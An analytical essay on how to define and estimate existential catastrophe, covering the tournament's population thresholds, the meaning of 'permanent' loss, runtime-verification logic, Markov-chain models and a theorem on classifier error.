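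Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the wording of the extinction question for AI. Forecasters had to estimate the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The threshold does all the work in this phrase, because an extinct species has a population of zero and so falls below 5,000 anyway. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, "extinction" in the tournament did not require literal extinction. A future in which 4,000 people survive and eventually repopulate the Earth meets the definition, while one with 6,000 survivors does not. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question with the same threshold, by lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*

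The tournament's other category, "catastrophe", meant an event that kills more than 10 percent of the population within five years. Astral Codex Ten observes that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20 percent of the world's population, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

Out of eight billion people, the first threshold requires 800 million deaths and the second requires all but 5,000 to die, which leaves fewer than one person in a million. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people. That would leave about three billion survivors, and the tournament's definitions would put the war in the same category as a pandemic that killed 900 million.

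After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely "human extinction" would be if artificial general intelligence had arisen by 2070, and this time they did not define extinction. A participant who pictured a few thousand survivors could reasonably have counted that outcome as extinction in the original question but not in the later one. Hadshar points out this difference when comparing the two sets of answers.

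### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a standard test for whether a question is clear enough to answer. Ronald Howard, who helped found the field at Stanford, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but cannot use judgment or guess what anyone meant. The question passes if she can answer yes or no without asking for clarification.

"Will there be an existential catastrophe this century?" fails immediately. The tournament's definitions do much better, but small changes of wording can still matter.

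Hadshar abbreviates the catastrophe definition as ">10% of humans die within 5 years". Astral Codex Ten describes an event that kills that many. A Metaculus question listed beside jzima (2017), *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, is whether the population will "decrease by at least 10%" during any five-year period. The clairvoyant could apply any of these similar definitions, but she would need to know which one to use, because they can give different answers about the same event. In an ordinary year there are roughly 60 million deaths and 130 million births, or 300 million deaths and 650 million births in five years. Suppose a pandemic kills another 600 million people over five years while births continue as usual. Total deaths are then 900 million, or 11 percent of eight billion people, which meets the abbreviated definition. The pandemic itself killed only 7.5 percent, so it does not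 meet the second. The population has fallen by only 250 million, or about 3 percent, so the answer to the Metaculus question is no. If the pandemic kills 900 million instead, it meets the first two definitions but still not the third.

Causes are harder to define. Suppose a military AI system misreads radar data, a president trusts it and launches missiles, and the war leaves 4,000 people alive. Did AI reduce the population below 5,000? The clairvoyant knows what the system reported and what the president was thinking, but she still can't tell how large a contribution must be to count as a cause. Some of the tournament's teams did mention the military use of AI as a route to nuclear war, and others mentioned engineered pathogens. The one-line question came with fuller resolution details, which are the right place to settle such cases. An estimator can avoid the problem by asking about extinction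 from any cause, as jzima does, but then her estimate won't measure how dangerous AI is.

The clairvoyant would also need to know whether uploaded people count as human. A market on the prediction site Manifold, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?*, defines humanity to include "any non-biological successors that biological humans voluntarily turned into". This covers people who freely choose to upload themselves, but it is unclear whether it covers people who would do so only because everyone else has and biological humans can no longer find work.

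The same market shows that a question can pass the test while a key phrase remains undefined. It concerns the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct before 2075 or inflict a fate worse than extinction, and its author plans to poll experts in 2100 on what probability would have been correct. The clairvoyant could report the poll's result without knowing what "a fate worse than extinction" means, but the experts would still have to interpret the phrase and might do so in quite different ways. One commenter also asked what would happen if the author was dead by 2100.

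Even a question that a clairvoyant could answer may be impossible for anyone else to answer. Estimates of deaths in the 1918 pandemic range from 17.4 million to 100 million, so historians still disagree about whether it killed more than 50 million people. Counting 4,900 scattered survivors would be at least as hard. The tournament dealt with part of this problem by scoring long-range forecasters on how well they predicted one another's answers. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, but it cannot show who was right about the world.

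### Rigour and relevance

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be useless. For example, "Will more than three meteorites land in Belgium in 2040?" is clear, but few people need the answer.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. We can score forecasts only if the questions are precise, but the questions people most want answered are usually broad and hard to settle. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner suggest approaching a large question through a cluster of small ones. For example, "Is the world becoming more dangerous?" is too broad to score, but we may learn something about it from the combined answers to precise questions about particular wars, treaties and weapons tests.

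The tournament illustrates both sides of the trade-off. Its threshold of 5,000 gave forecasters something definite to think about, and they took it seriously. Hadshar quotes several teams who saw the difficulty of killing almost everyone as a reason for a low estimate. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which an AI would have no particular reason to exterminate.

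These are good arguments about whether the population will fall below 5,000, but they have little bearing on whether humanity will lose control of its future. An AI system that ignored remote villages could still take permanent control of every government, and the villagers would be no more able to reverse this than anyone else. A low estimate based on the number of people living in the Sahara should not reassure someone who is mainly worried about such a takeover.

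Smaller questions can also fail to address the main disagreement. The tournament included dozens of shorter-range questions, and the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 of them while disagreeing strongly about extinction. The short-range questions were more rigorous because someone could check the answers within a few years. But if both groups expect the same things to happen by 2030, the events of the next few years will do little to settle their disagreement about extinction.

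### Seven futures

To see what a simple rule leaves out, the estimator can make a rough list of futures, ideally ones that test different parts of the rule, and apply the rule to each. If the rule uses a population threshold, she should include one future that briefly crosses it and another that stays just above it permanently. A disaster that ends after the rule's cutoff date will test the time horizon, and an unusual kind of survivor will test the word "human". She should also include a catastrophe that doesn't involve a small population.

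The following example and its percentages are invented. An estimator uses the simple definition "fewer than 5,000 humans are alive at some time before 2100", where "human" means a biological human. The event she intends to capture is a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects because of something that happens this century. Given her views about value, this includes permanent disempowerment but not a willing transition to digital life, which in this example is complete by 2090.

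| Future | Probability | Meets the predicate | In the intended event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies before 2100 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| The population falls to 3,000 and recovers | 0.1% | Yes | No |
| Permanent disempowerment, with billions alive | 4% | No | Yes |
| Permanent collapse, with ten million alive | 1% | No | Yes |
| Extinction in 2150 from a cause before 2100 | 1% | No | Yes |
| Willing replacement by flourishing digital descendants | 0.9% | Yes | No |
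| Humanity flourishes | 91% | No | No |

The simple rule has a probability of 2 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 3 percent, and the intended event has a probability of 2 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 8 percent. Someone comparing the two totals might conclude that the rule is wrong by five percentage points.

In fact, it sorts more futures wrongly than that. It wrongly excludes disempowerment, collapse and the late extinction, which have a total probability of 6 percent. It also wrongly includes the recovery and the digital descendants, which add up to 1 percent. The error of the predicate, which the February 2026 essay calls ambiguity, is therefore 7 percent. If $w_+$ is the probability of the futures that the rule wrongly includes and $w_-$ is the probability of those it wrongly excludes, then

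$$P(\text{predicate}) - P(\text{intended event}) = w_+ - w_-$$

$$\text{error} = w_+ + w_-$$

The difference between the totals is 1 − 6 = −5 points, while the error is 1 + 6 = 7 points. The difference can never be larger in size than the error, and the two are equal in size only when all the mistakes go in the same direction. If the estimator had given 6 percent to the digital descendants and 85.9 percent to flourishing, the predicate's probability would have been 8.1 percent. That total is almost right, but three-quarters of it would come from futures she does not consider catastrophes.

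The two events have only one future in common, the one in which everyone dies before 2100, so the rule covers 2 of the 8 percentage points that worry her.

Now suppose she changes her mind about the digital descendants, perhaps because she comes to doubt that they would be conscious. The intended event now has a probability of 8.9 percent. The predicate still has a probability of 3 percent, but it now sorts that future correctly, so the error falls to 6.1 percent. The difference between the totals, however, grows from 5 points to 5.9. The predicate sorts futures better than before, even though its total is further from the one she wants.

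The same thing can happen when she corrects a mistake in the rule. Suppose she keeps her original view and adds an exception for people who willingly become digital. The predicate's probability then falls to 2.1 percent, further from 8 percent than before, but the error also falls, from 7 percent to 6.1. If she judged her drafts only by how close their totals were to 8 percent, she would reject the better one. The exception also adds a new problem, because the clairvoyant would need a definition of "willingly" to apply the rule.

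She already has a probability for each line, so she could report 8 percent, but other people might understand "permanent disempowerment" differently, and nobody could check their answers against hers. The simple rule gives them a shared question. She can see from the list how far an answer to that question falls short of an answer to her own.

The error depends on her beliefs as well as on the wording. Someone who gives disempowerment a probability of only 0.1 percent, and adds the difference to flourishing, would calculate an error of 3.1 percent for the same predicate. For a person who thinks that nearly every bad future ends in extinction before 2100, a simple population rule may be good enough. A list of seven futures is also coarse. "Humanity flourishes" covers many different histories, and she might categorize some of them differently if she described them in more detail.

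### Thresholds above zero

Conservation biologists have used population thresholds for decades. Lev Ginzburg and colleagues introduced the term "quasi-extinction" in 1982 for a fall below a chosen population size. That size is usually greater than zero because a very small population may be doomed even while some of its members are alive. They may be too closely related, may not find one another, or may all be the same sex. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly notes that a catastrophe could cause human extinction by leaving survivors who cannot support themselves or reproduce.

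There is also a mathematical reason. Many models multiply the population by a random growth factor each year, and repeated multiplication by positive numbers never gives exactly zero. To get a probability of extinction from such a model, the biologist has to choose a small number that is close enough. In the simplest version, with no long-term tendency to grow or shrink, the probability of falling to the threshold at some time in the next $T$ years is approximately

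$$P = 2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\ln(N_0/N_q)}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the present population, $N_q$ is the threshold, $\sigma$ measures how much the logarithm of the population varies from year to year, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula treats the logarithm of the population as a random walk. The risk is lower when the logarithm has further to fall to reach the threshold, compared with how far it typically moves in the time available.

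For an invented population of 10,000 animals with $\sigma = 0.3$, meaning its size typically changes by about 30 percent a year, the risk of falling to a threshold of 1,000 within 50 years is 28 percent. The risk drops to 3 percent with a threshold of 100 and to about 0.1 percent with a threshold of 10. If a biologist called all three figures "the risk of extinction", they would look like conflicting estimates for the same population, differing by a factor of more than 200.

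The choice of threshold also changes risk estimates for real animals. In *Quasi-extinction risk and population targets for the Eastern, migratory population of monarch butterflies*, Brice Semmens and colleagues (2016) estimated the risk of quasi-extinction for the monarchs that winter in central Mexico. Over 20 years, the risk ranged from 11 to 57 percent across the thresholds they considered plausible. They also warned that these estimates were highly uncertain, so the threshold was not the only source of doubt.

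The tournament's 5,000 is a quasi-extinction threshold for humans. One way to judge such a threshold is to estimate how often a population that falls below it dies out. On a Metaculus question listed beside jzima's, 44 people had given a 22 percent chance that humans would go extinct within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100. If they are right, most of the futures that a 400 million threshold would count as extinction would not end in extinction within those 20 years. The group was small and nobody can check its forecast yet, but the forecast suggests that the number of survivors is a poor guide to extinction until it gets very low.

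A low threshold can be arbitrary in other ways. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks, hoped to wipe out everyone except its several thousand members. Had it succeeded, whether the event met the tournament's definition might have depended on whether the cult had 4,900 members or 5,100. Few people would think this difference mattered morally, and it might not have much effect on humanity's chances of recovery either.

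Raising the threshold to 50 million in the seven-future example would correctly include the permanent collapse at ten million people, reducing the error from 7 to 6 percent. But a higher threshold can also include futures by mistake. If 0.5 of the 91 points for flourishing belong to futures in which the population drops to 30 million and then recovers fully, half of the improvement disappears. And no threshold helps with disempowerment, which accounts for 4 of the original 7 points of error, unless it is so high that it also includes almost every future in which people are doing well. Counting works for a biologist who worries that a butterfly population will die out, but it doesn't measure the danger of a permanent dictatorship.

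### Signs that a predicate is too simple

An estimator should consider a more detailed rule, or a different quantity, if she notices any of the following:

- She can think of a fairly likely future that she would call a catastrophe and that does not meet the predicate.
- The harm she fears could happen without changing the answer. Eight billion free people and eight billion powerless ones give the same headcount.
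- Some of the futures that meet the predicate are ones she would welcome.
- Her reasons for giving a low probability are mostly about the threshold, such as the difficulty of reaching every island, and would not reassure her about the outcome she has in mind.
- An equally sensible threshold or date gives an estimate several times higher or lower.
- The total looks right only because wrongly included futures make up for wrongly excluded ones.
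- People who disagree strongly about the danger give nearly the same probability for the predicate.

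## Handling the word "permanent"

An estimator who counts dictatorship and collapse as well as extinction has to separate disasters that last from those that end. Definitions usually do this with the word "permanently", but we can't tell from any finite part of a future that a loss is permanent unless we already know something about what can happen afterward.

### Three predicates and what settles them

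We can represent a future as an endless record with one entry per year. Each entry shows whether anyone is alive and whether it is a "good year", meaning that humanity still has, or has regained, most of its original prospects.

The record up to the end of 2100 settles "extinct by 2100", and nothing that happens afterwards can change the answer.

"Extinct at some time" sets no time limit. If the last human dies in 2340, the record up to then confirms that the condition was met. But while people are alive, no record can refute it, because humanity might still die out later.

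Permanent loss means that, from some time on, there is never another good year. A finite record can neither confirm nor refute this. Suppose that civilisation collapses in 2090 and the survivors live as foragers for 50,000 years. This does not confirm a permanent loss, because their descendants might rebuild in the following century. Rebuilding would not rule one out, since civilisation might collapse again and never recover.

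In the table, $x_t$ means that nobody is alive at the end of year $t$, $g_t$ means that $t$ is a good year, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every".

| Predicate | Logical form | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct by 2100 | $x_{2100}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Extinct at some time | $\exists t\; x_t$ | Yes | No |
| Permanent loss | $\exists t\, \forall s > t\; \neg g_s$ | No | No |

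A small change in a predicate's meaning can move it to a different row. "Extinct at some time" is confirmable if it means that the population reaches zero in some year, which Torres calls demographic extinction. Terminal extinction, in which humanity also never comes back, has the same form as permanent loss, because machines might regrow humans from frozen cells after any number of years without people. An estimator who thinks this is impossible can ignore the difference, but then the record confirms terminal extinction only when combined with her belief that nobody will come back.

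### Tail events and the second level

Permanent loss is a *tail event*, meaning that changing any finite opening stretch of a future does not affect whether it belongs to the event. If a future has no good years after 5000, the loss is still permanent even if we make every year before 3000 a good one. "Extinct by 2100" is not a tail event, because changing what happens in 2100 can change whether it is true. "Extinct at some time" isn't one either. If humanity is extinct for only one year before machines regrow it, changing that year makes the statement false.

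No classifier can sort every possible record correctly for a tail event, unless the event includes all of them or none. A classifier has to stop after reading some finite stretch of a record. If that stretch replaces the opening of two other records, one with a permanent loss and one without, their correct answers stay the same, because changing a finite opening doesn't affect whether a tail event occurs. But the classifier reads the same stretch in both and gives the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. The theorem on classifier error in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* starts from this fact.

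Logicians use the *arithmetical hierarchy* to rank predicates by how many times they switch between "there is" and "for every", when these range over an unlimited number of cases. "Extinct by 2100" needs neither phrase. "Extinct at some time" needs only "there is", and its opposite, "in every year, someone is alive", needs only "for every", so both are on the first level. The question of whether a computer program ever stops is also on the first level, because if it does stop, we can find out by running it and waiting. Permanent loss is on the second level because it needs "there is" followed by "for every".

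The second level is harder because one good year can't rule out permanent loss. Loss is permanent if at least one claim in an endless list is true: "no good year after 2100", "no good year after 2101", and so on. A good year in 2500 refutes every claim up to "no good year after 2499", but infinitely many claims remain, and any of them could still be true.

A predicate can be on the second level without being a tail event. For example, many estimators want to ask about a permanent loss *caused by something that happens this century*. This isn't a tail event, because removing this century's disaster from the record can change the answer. Still, no finite record can confirm such a loss, because it must be permanent. The proof in the LessWrong essay assumes a tail event, so it would need a small repair to cover this case. It would have to start from futures in which the disaster has already happened.

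### Monitors that answer "undecided"

Software engineers work with the same logical forms. Many programs, such as web servers, are supposed to run indefinitely. Engineers call checking a program while it runs *runtime verification*, and they can see only what the program has done so far. They often write their requirements in linear temporal logic, in which F means "eventually" and G means "always".

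*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) illustrates the notation with standard control problems. Keeping a pole balanced is "G up", getting a car to the top of a hill is "F goal", and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is "F G up". Permanent loss has the same form as the pendulum problem, because from some point on, no year is a good one.

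Properties of this form are called *persistence properties*. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) places them on the second level of a related hierarchy, as "countable unions of closed sets". Here, a closed set is a property that a finite record can refute whenever it is false. Each property in the list that begins "no good year after 2100" is closed, and permanent loss is their union.

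A *monitor* is a program that reads a record as it grows and gives a verdict at each step. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a logic in which it can give three verdicts. If $u$ is the record so far and $\varphi$ is the property, then

$$[u \models_3 \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every endless continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if no endless continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ ? & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

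For "extinct by 2100", the monitor outputs "?" until the end of 2100 and then gives a final verdict. For "extinct at some time", it outputs "?" until the last human dies and then outputs "true". For permanent loss, it outputs "?" forever. Amjad and colleagues note that no finite record can confirm or refute a property of this form. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), also list "eventually always" among the properties that are not monitorable. Researchers in the field call a record "ugly" if no continuation will ever produce a verdict, and for permanent loss this is true of every record, including the empty one.

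Some definitions combine different forms, such as "nobody is alive on 31 December 2100, or there is a permanent loss", which resembles Bostrom's wording. The monitor can return "true" if everyone is dead on that date, but it will never give a verdict if anyone is alive. Amjad and colleagues call such properties *weakly monitorable*, because at least one finite record settles them.

An estimator can't always check a list of endpoints one at a time. The statement "*a* happens at some time, or *a* fails to happen at some time" is true before we have read anything, though both halves are still undecided. Something similar could happen with a definition that covers extinction and permanent disempowerment. Suppose the survivors of a war are certain either to die out or to fall under a regime that nobody can remove, but we don't yet know which. Separate monitors for the two endpoints would both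 return "?", while a monitor for the union could already return "true".

Some monitors return a provisional verdict instead of "?". *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes one that adds the verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false". For "extinct at some time", this monitor would return "presumably false" for as long as anyone was alive. If humanity is certain to die out eventually, that verdict would be wrong the whole time, so an estimator should not treat it as a probability.

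These results assume that anything could follow a given record. Bollig treats this as a special case, in which the observer knows nothing about how the system works. In one of his examples, the observer knows that a system will run normally until either an error or a harmless signal occurs, and that neither will occur after that. Once the harmless signal occurs, the observer can conclude that there will never be an error, which no finite record could confirm without that knowledge.

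An estimator can use a model of the world in the same way. If her model assumes that nobody can return after extinction, she can confirm a permanent loss from a record that ends in extinction. If it also includes a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, she can confirm a permanent loss once that dictatorship appears in the record. With enough of these points of no return, a finite record lets her determine whether a loss is permanent in most futures, but only because she has assumed that nobody can recover from them.

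### "Never recovers" and "can no longer recover"

People use "permanent loss" both for a loss from which humanity never recovers and for one from which it can no longer recover. The first meaning depends on what actually happens, so it includes losses from which humanity could have recovered but never does.

Suppose a war in 2090 leaves a few million survivors with good land, fuel and engineering textbooks. They could rebuild, but each generation prefers village life, and after 200,000 years their last descendants die in an ice age. This future is a catastrophe if "permanent" means that they never recover. If it means that they cannot recover, the future is not a catastrophe, at least until the ice age, because they were able to rebuild until then.

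If humanity can no longer recover, it never will, so the probability that it can no longer recover can't be higher than the probability that it never recovers. The difference between the two is the probability that humanity could have recovered but did not.

Greaves describes a worldwide dictatorship that people have about a 1 percent chance of ever overthrowing. Out of 100 such futures, we would expect humanity to recover in one and never recover in the other 99. If "can no longer recover" means that recovery is strictly impossible, none of the 100 counts while that chance remains. If it means that the chance of recovery is below 2 percent, all 100 count, including the one that recovers. To estimate how likely the future is to go badly, we should use "never recovers", which gives 99.

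"Can no longer recover" is also harder to apply, because an ordinary record shows only what happened. The estimator could also record for each year whether recovery is still possible, but she would need a rule for deciding this. As with "potential", a rule that ignores freak possibilities has to depend on how probable recovery is. "Can no longer recover" then becomes "is very unlikely to recover", so the estimator has to choose a threshold and specify whose probabilities to use.

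People living in a future might never find out which kind they are in. Bollig discusses the related problem of detecting a hidden fault from a system's visible behaviour. In one of his examples, the system behaves the same way with or without the fault, so an observer never learns of it. In another, the fault always produces a visible sign eventually, but there is no limit on how long this can take. A secret lock-in of the kind Greaves describes could take either form. This is less of a problem for someone simulating the future, because she can look up facts in her model that its inhabitants can't observe.

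Whether the two meanings give different probabilities depends on how the chance of recovery changes over time. Suppose that survivors have a 1 percent chance of recovering in each century, indefinitely. The chance that they have not yet recovered is 37 percent after 100 centuries and about 0.004 percent after 1,000, and the chance that they never recover is zero. If they instead had a 1 percent chance of ever recovering, the chance that they never recover would be 99 percent.

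Now suppose that the chance declines as people forget what they knew. It is 1/4 in the first century, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The probability of never recovering is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Recovery is possible in every century, but in half of these futures it never happens. An estimator who expects the chance of recovery to fade like this needs to say which of the two meanings of "permanent" she intends.

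### If every civilisation ends

Taken literally, "never recovers" has the same problem as "extinction". If every civilisation ends eventually, every future has a last good year, even one in which humanity flourishes for a trillion years. The probability that "from some time on, there is never another good year" is then 100 percent.

The usual remedy is the word "premature", which could mean "before a certain date", such as the year 1,000,000, or "before a certain milestone". A date gives the predicate a horizon. Bostrom uses a milestone, counting extinction before technological maturity. In temporal logic, this has the form "not mature until extinct", and Bollig lists properties of the form "*p* until *r*" as monitorable. The predicate is confirmed if extinction comes first and refuted if maturity does. If every civilisation ends eventually, one of the two must happen, so there is always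 an answer eventually, even without a set date.

"Premature" could also mean "earlier than humanity would otherwise have died out". This may be the most natural meaning, but like definitions based on potential, it requires comparing what happened with a future that did not happen.

When people survive, "permanent" usually has to mean something like "for as long as humanity could have lasted". Greaves points out a further ambiguity with an example in which a sadist tortures an astronomical number of people, but life returns to normal after 2200. The loss is permanent in one sense, because it will always be true that the sadist destroyed most of the value that people in the 2020s expected. In another sense, a loss is permanent only if, at every later time, the value still to come is much lower than it would have been. By this standard, the loss ends when life returns to normal.

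A more practical solution is to replace "permanently" with a length of time, such as "a loss that begins before 2100 and lasts for at least 1,000 years". Someone with the historical record up to 3100 could tell whether such a loss had occurred. This definition excludes Bostrom's ten-year Reich and includes one that lasts for 50,000 years. It also includes a dictatorship that falls after 1,200 years, which the word "permanent" would exclude. If the estimator thinks that few regimes would last for 1,000 years and then fall, including them will hardly affect her estimate.

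The logical argument against classifiers requires endless futures, so the end of the universe also weakens it. If nothing can happen after some remote date, that date is a horizon, and a classifier could in principle process the entire record up to it. Such a simulation would take too long to run in practice, but the question would still be decidable.

### A probability without a classifier

The LessWrong essay claims that when a model is too complicated to solve with equations, an estimator can calculate the probability of doom only by simulating futures and scoring each one with a classifier. For simpler models, we can calculate the probability of a permanent loss without classifying any futures, so the word "permanent" does not have to cause errors in every calculation.

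The following model and its numbers are invented. Civilisation is always in one of five states: thriving, collapse, secure, locked-in loss or extinct. Each step lasts a century. The probabilities for the next century depend only on the present state, which makes the model a *Markov chain*.

| Present state | To thriving | To collapse | To secure | To locked-in loss | To extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
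| Thriving | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Collapse | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Once civilisation enters any of the other three states, it never leaves. Thriving and secure centuries count as good, so a permanent loss means ending up extinct or in locked-in loss.

Let $h_T$ be the probability of a permanent loss starting from thriving, and $h_C$ the probability starting from collapse. Each one is an average over what could happen in the next century:

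$$h_T = 0.84\,h_T + 0.10\,h_C + 0.01$$

$$h_C = 0.6\,h_T + 0.2\,h_C + 0.1 + 0.1$$

The secure state adds nothing to the first equation because it never leads to a loss. The second equation simplifies to $h_C = 0.75\,h_T + 0.25$. Substituting this into the first gives $0.085\,h_T = 0.035$, so $h_T = 7/17$, or about 41 percent. The probability from collapse is $h_C = 19/34$, or about 56 percent.

This is the exact probability of a second-level predicate, and we obtained it without classifying any futures. The same method gives a 26 percent probability of extinction at some time. The probability of extinction within ten centuries is 14 percent.

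A simulation of this model would approach the same result. After 1,000 years, about 21 percent of the simulated futures would have ended in extinction or locked-in loss, 33 percent would be secure, and 46 percent would still be undecided. After 5,000 years, fewer than 2 percent would still be undecided.

If we remove the secure state, so that a thriving civilisation stays thriving with probability 0.89, the first equation becomes $0.11\,h_T = 0.10\,h_C + 0.01$, and the solution is $h_T = 1$. Permanent loss is certain because every century, without end, brings another chance of it.

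A theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov gives a more general reason why the answer can jump like this. If every century were independent of the others, any tail event would have a probability of exactly 0 or 1. To get an estimate in between, such as 41 percent, we need a model in which an early event can affect all of later history. The invented chain allows this because it has states that civilisation never leaves.

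The result also depends on the assumption that a society never leaves locked-in loss or the secure state. If a society in locked-in loss has a one-in-a-million chance per century of returning to thriving, every lock-in eventually ends, only extinction is permanent, and the probability of permanent loss falls from 41 to 31 percent. A one-in-a-hundred chance gives the same 31 percent. If we instead keep the lock-in permanent and give the secure state a one-in-a-million chance of slipping back to thriving, permanent loss becomes certain.

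No realistic amount of evidence could distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from zero. Yang and colleagues prove a similar limit for programs that learn to act by trial and error. If the goal has no fixed horizon, no program can be guaranteed to act near-optimally in an unknown environment after any finite number of trials. In their example, everything depends on a transition with probability $p$, and the chance of observing it in $N$ attempts is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million per century, the chance of observing the transition in 1,000 centuries is at most about 0.1 percent. Their theorem is about choosing actions, but the same difficulty applies to estimating the chance that a regime will last forever.

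Setting a time horizon removes most of this sensitivity. A one-in-a-million chance of escape from locked-in loss changes the probability of being in that state after ten centuries by less than 0.0001 percentage points. The equations can sort futures, but an estimate of *permanent* loss still depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

### Models that can run any program

We could solve the chain because it has only five states and we knew all the transition probabilities. The essay deals with "computationally universal" models, which can carry out any computation a computer can. It mentions complex simulations of many interacting agents and long histories written by language models.

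For such models, no general method can calculate the probability of a permanent loss. For example, a simulated society might collapse and then search for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Each time it finds a new pair, it has one good century and then collapses again. If there are infinitely many pairs, good centuries keep returning and the probability of permanent loss is 0. Otherwise, the good centuries eventually stop and the probability is 1. Calculating the probability therefore requires settling the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs. The society could run any other search instead, so a general method would have to determine whether any given search keeps succeeding forever, which no program can do.

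No single method works for every universal model, though some of them may still be possible to analyse. A simulation on a real computer with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, so if it uses fresh random numbers at each step, it is in principle a very large Markov chain. But even one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, and nobody could write down that many equations. In practice, the estimator would have to run a sample of futures and stop at some point, as the essay says, but she could report the undecided ones as a range instead of forcing a yes or no from each.

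The essay gives little reason to think that people estimate existential risk with models of this kind. It acknowledges in a footnote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky, its main examples, "aren't running competing simulations". It adds in another that language models with added memory can probably run any program, but this doesn't show that anyone has used one to estimate a probability of doom. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave their own judgments. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of collapse, and a 20 percent chance that any collapse would be final, is using something much closer to the five-state chain. She may be badly wrong about both figures, but she can estimate them without a program that can recognise a permanent loss.

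The essay also answers people who would rather define the event formally than use simulations. It argues that two people may define permanent loss differently and so calculate the probabilities of different events. This objection applies to the chain, because someone had to decide that locked-in loss counted as a loss. Another person who thinks life in that state would be good enough could accept every number in the table, count only extinction as a permanent loss, and get 26 percent instead of 41.

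## What greater precision costs: the formal trade-off

A classifier for a permanent loss has to answer after reading only part of the record, so it always misclassifies some futures. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contains a theorem, the "Precision-Robustness Tradeoff", about the size of this error. Roughly, any classifier with a short program has at least a certain amount of error, and a classifier that is right about every simple future has a long program that can't be shortened.

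### The assumptions

In the theorem, futures are infinite strings of bits, and their probabilities come from the universal prior, which gives more weight to futures that short programs can print. A future's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

The event has to be a tail event, with at least one computable future inside it and at least one outside it. A future is computable if some program prints it. These conditions are easy to meet. For example, let each bit stand for a year, with 1 for a good year and 0 for any other, and let the event be "all zeros from some point on". The all-zeros future is in this event, the all-ones future is not, and a very short program can print either.

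The claim about long programs also requires the event to be *complete* for the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which means a program can turn any question of the form "is there a point after which this never happens again?" into a future that belongs to the event exactly when the answer is yes. The collapsed society that has one good century for each new pair of twin primes is one such future.

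The toy event is complete, but the essay assumes without proof that the loss of humanity's potential is too. Whether it is depends on which futures the estimator considers possible. If extinction is the only loss she counts and it is irreversible, "permanent loss" means the same as "extinct at some time", which is only on the first level. For the loss to be complete, she must allow for futures in which humanity's fortunes rise and fall for ever in step with an arbitrary computation. The universal prior gives all of these some probability, but few forecasters would think of including them.

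### The minimum error

Let $C$ be a classifier, $K(C)$ the length in bits of its shortest program, and $\varepsilon$ its error under the universal prior. Then

$$\varepsilon \ge 2^{-(K(C)+c)}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the event and the encoding but is the same for every classifier.

For example, suppose a classifier for the toy event reads 1,000 bits and outputs yes if the last ten are zeros. If the future is 1,000 zeros followed by ones for ever, the classifier outputs yes, but the correct output is no, because every year after the first thousand is good. A very short program can generate this future by printing 1,000 zeros and then ones for ever.

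A classifier that reads a million bits makes the same mistake about a future of a million zeros followed by ones, and printing that future takes hardly any more code. Reading further makes the misclassified future complicated only if the stopping point is hard to describe, and then the classifier's program has to contain that description.

The proof works the same way for any classifier. We run it on an endless string of zeros and note how many bits it reads before it stops. If it outputs no, it is wrong, because endless zeros are a permanent loss. If it outputs yes, we keep the zeros it has read and put ones after them. The classifier reads the same bits and gives the same output, which is now wrong.

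A program that prints this misclassified future needs only a copy of the classifier and fixed instructions for running it, counting the bits and printing the result. The future's complexity is therefore at most $K(C)$ plus a constant $c$, so its probability under the universal prior is at least $2^{-(K(C)+c)}$. The classifier's error is then at least the minimum in the formula, even if it misclassifies no other future.

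The last step depends on the prior. If we instead treated every year as an independent coin toss, each endless future would have probability zero, so being wrong about one of them would add nothing to the error.

### How much the minimum matters

If we ignore $c$, the guaranteed error is about one in a million for a 20-bit classifier and about $10^{-30}$ for a 100-bit one. Each additional bit halves it. An estimator needs at least ten bits to get the error below one in a thousand, and at least twenty to get it below one in a million.

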